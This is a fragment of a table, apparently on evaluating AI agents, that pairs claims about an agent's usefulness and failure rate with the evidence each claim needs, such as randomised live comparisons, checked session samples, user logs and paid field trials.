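| Version B serves current customers better than version A | A randomised comparison in live use, with an outcome that does not rest on satisfaction alone | *A/B Agent*: 10% of live traffic per round, plus an equal control group |
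| Serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions | About 3,000 randomly chosen live sessions, all checked, with no serious failure | – |
| People often correct the agent or discard its work | Logs from a representative group of users | – |
| The agent saves people time on their own work | A randomised field trial that also records who declined and which tasks they held back | METR paid $50 an hour, and $150 in its earlier trial |
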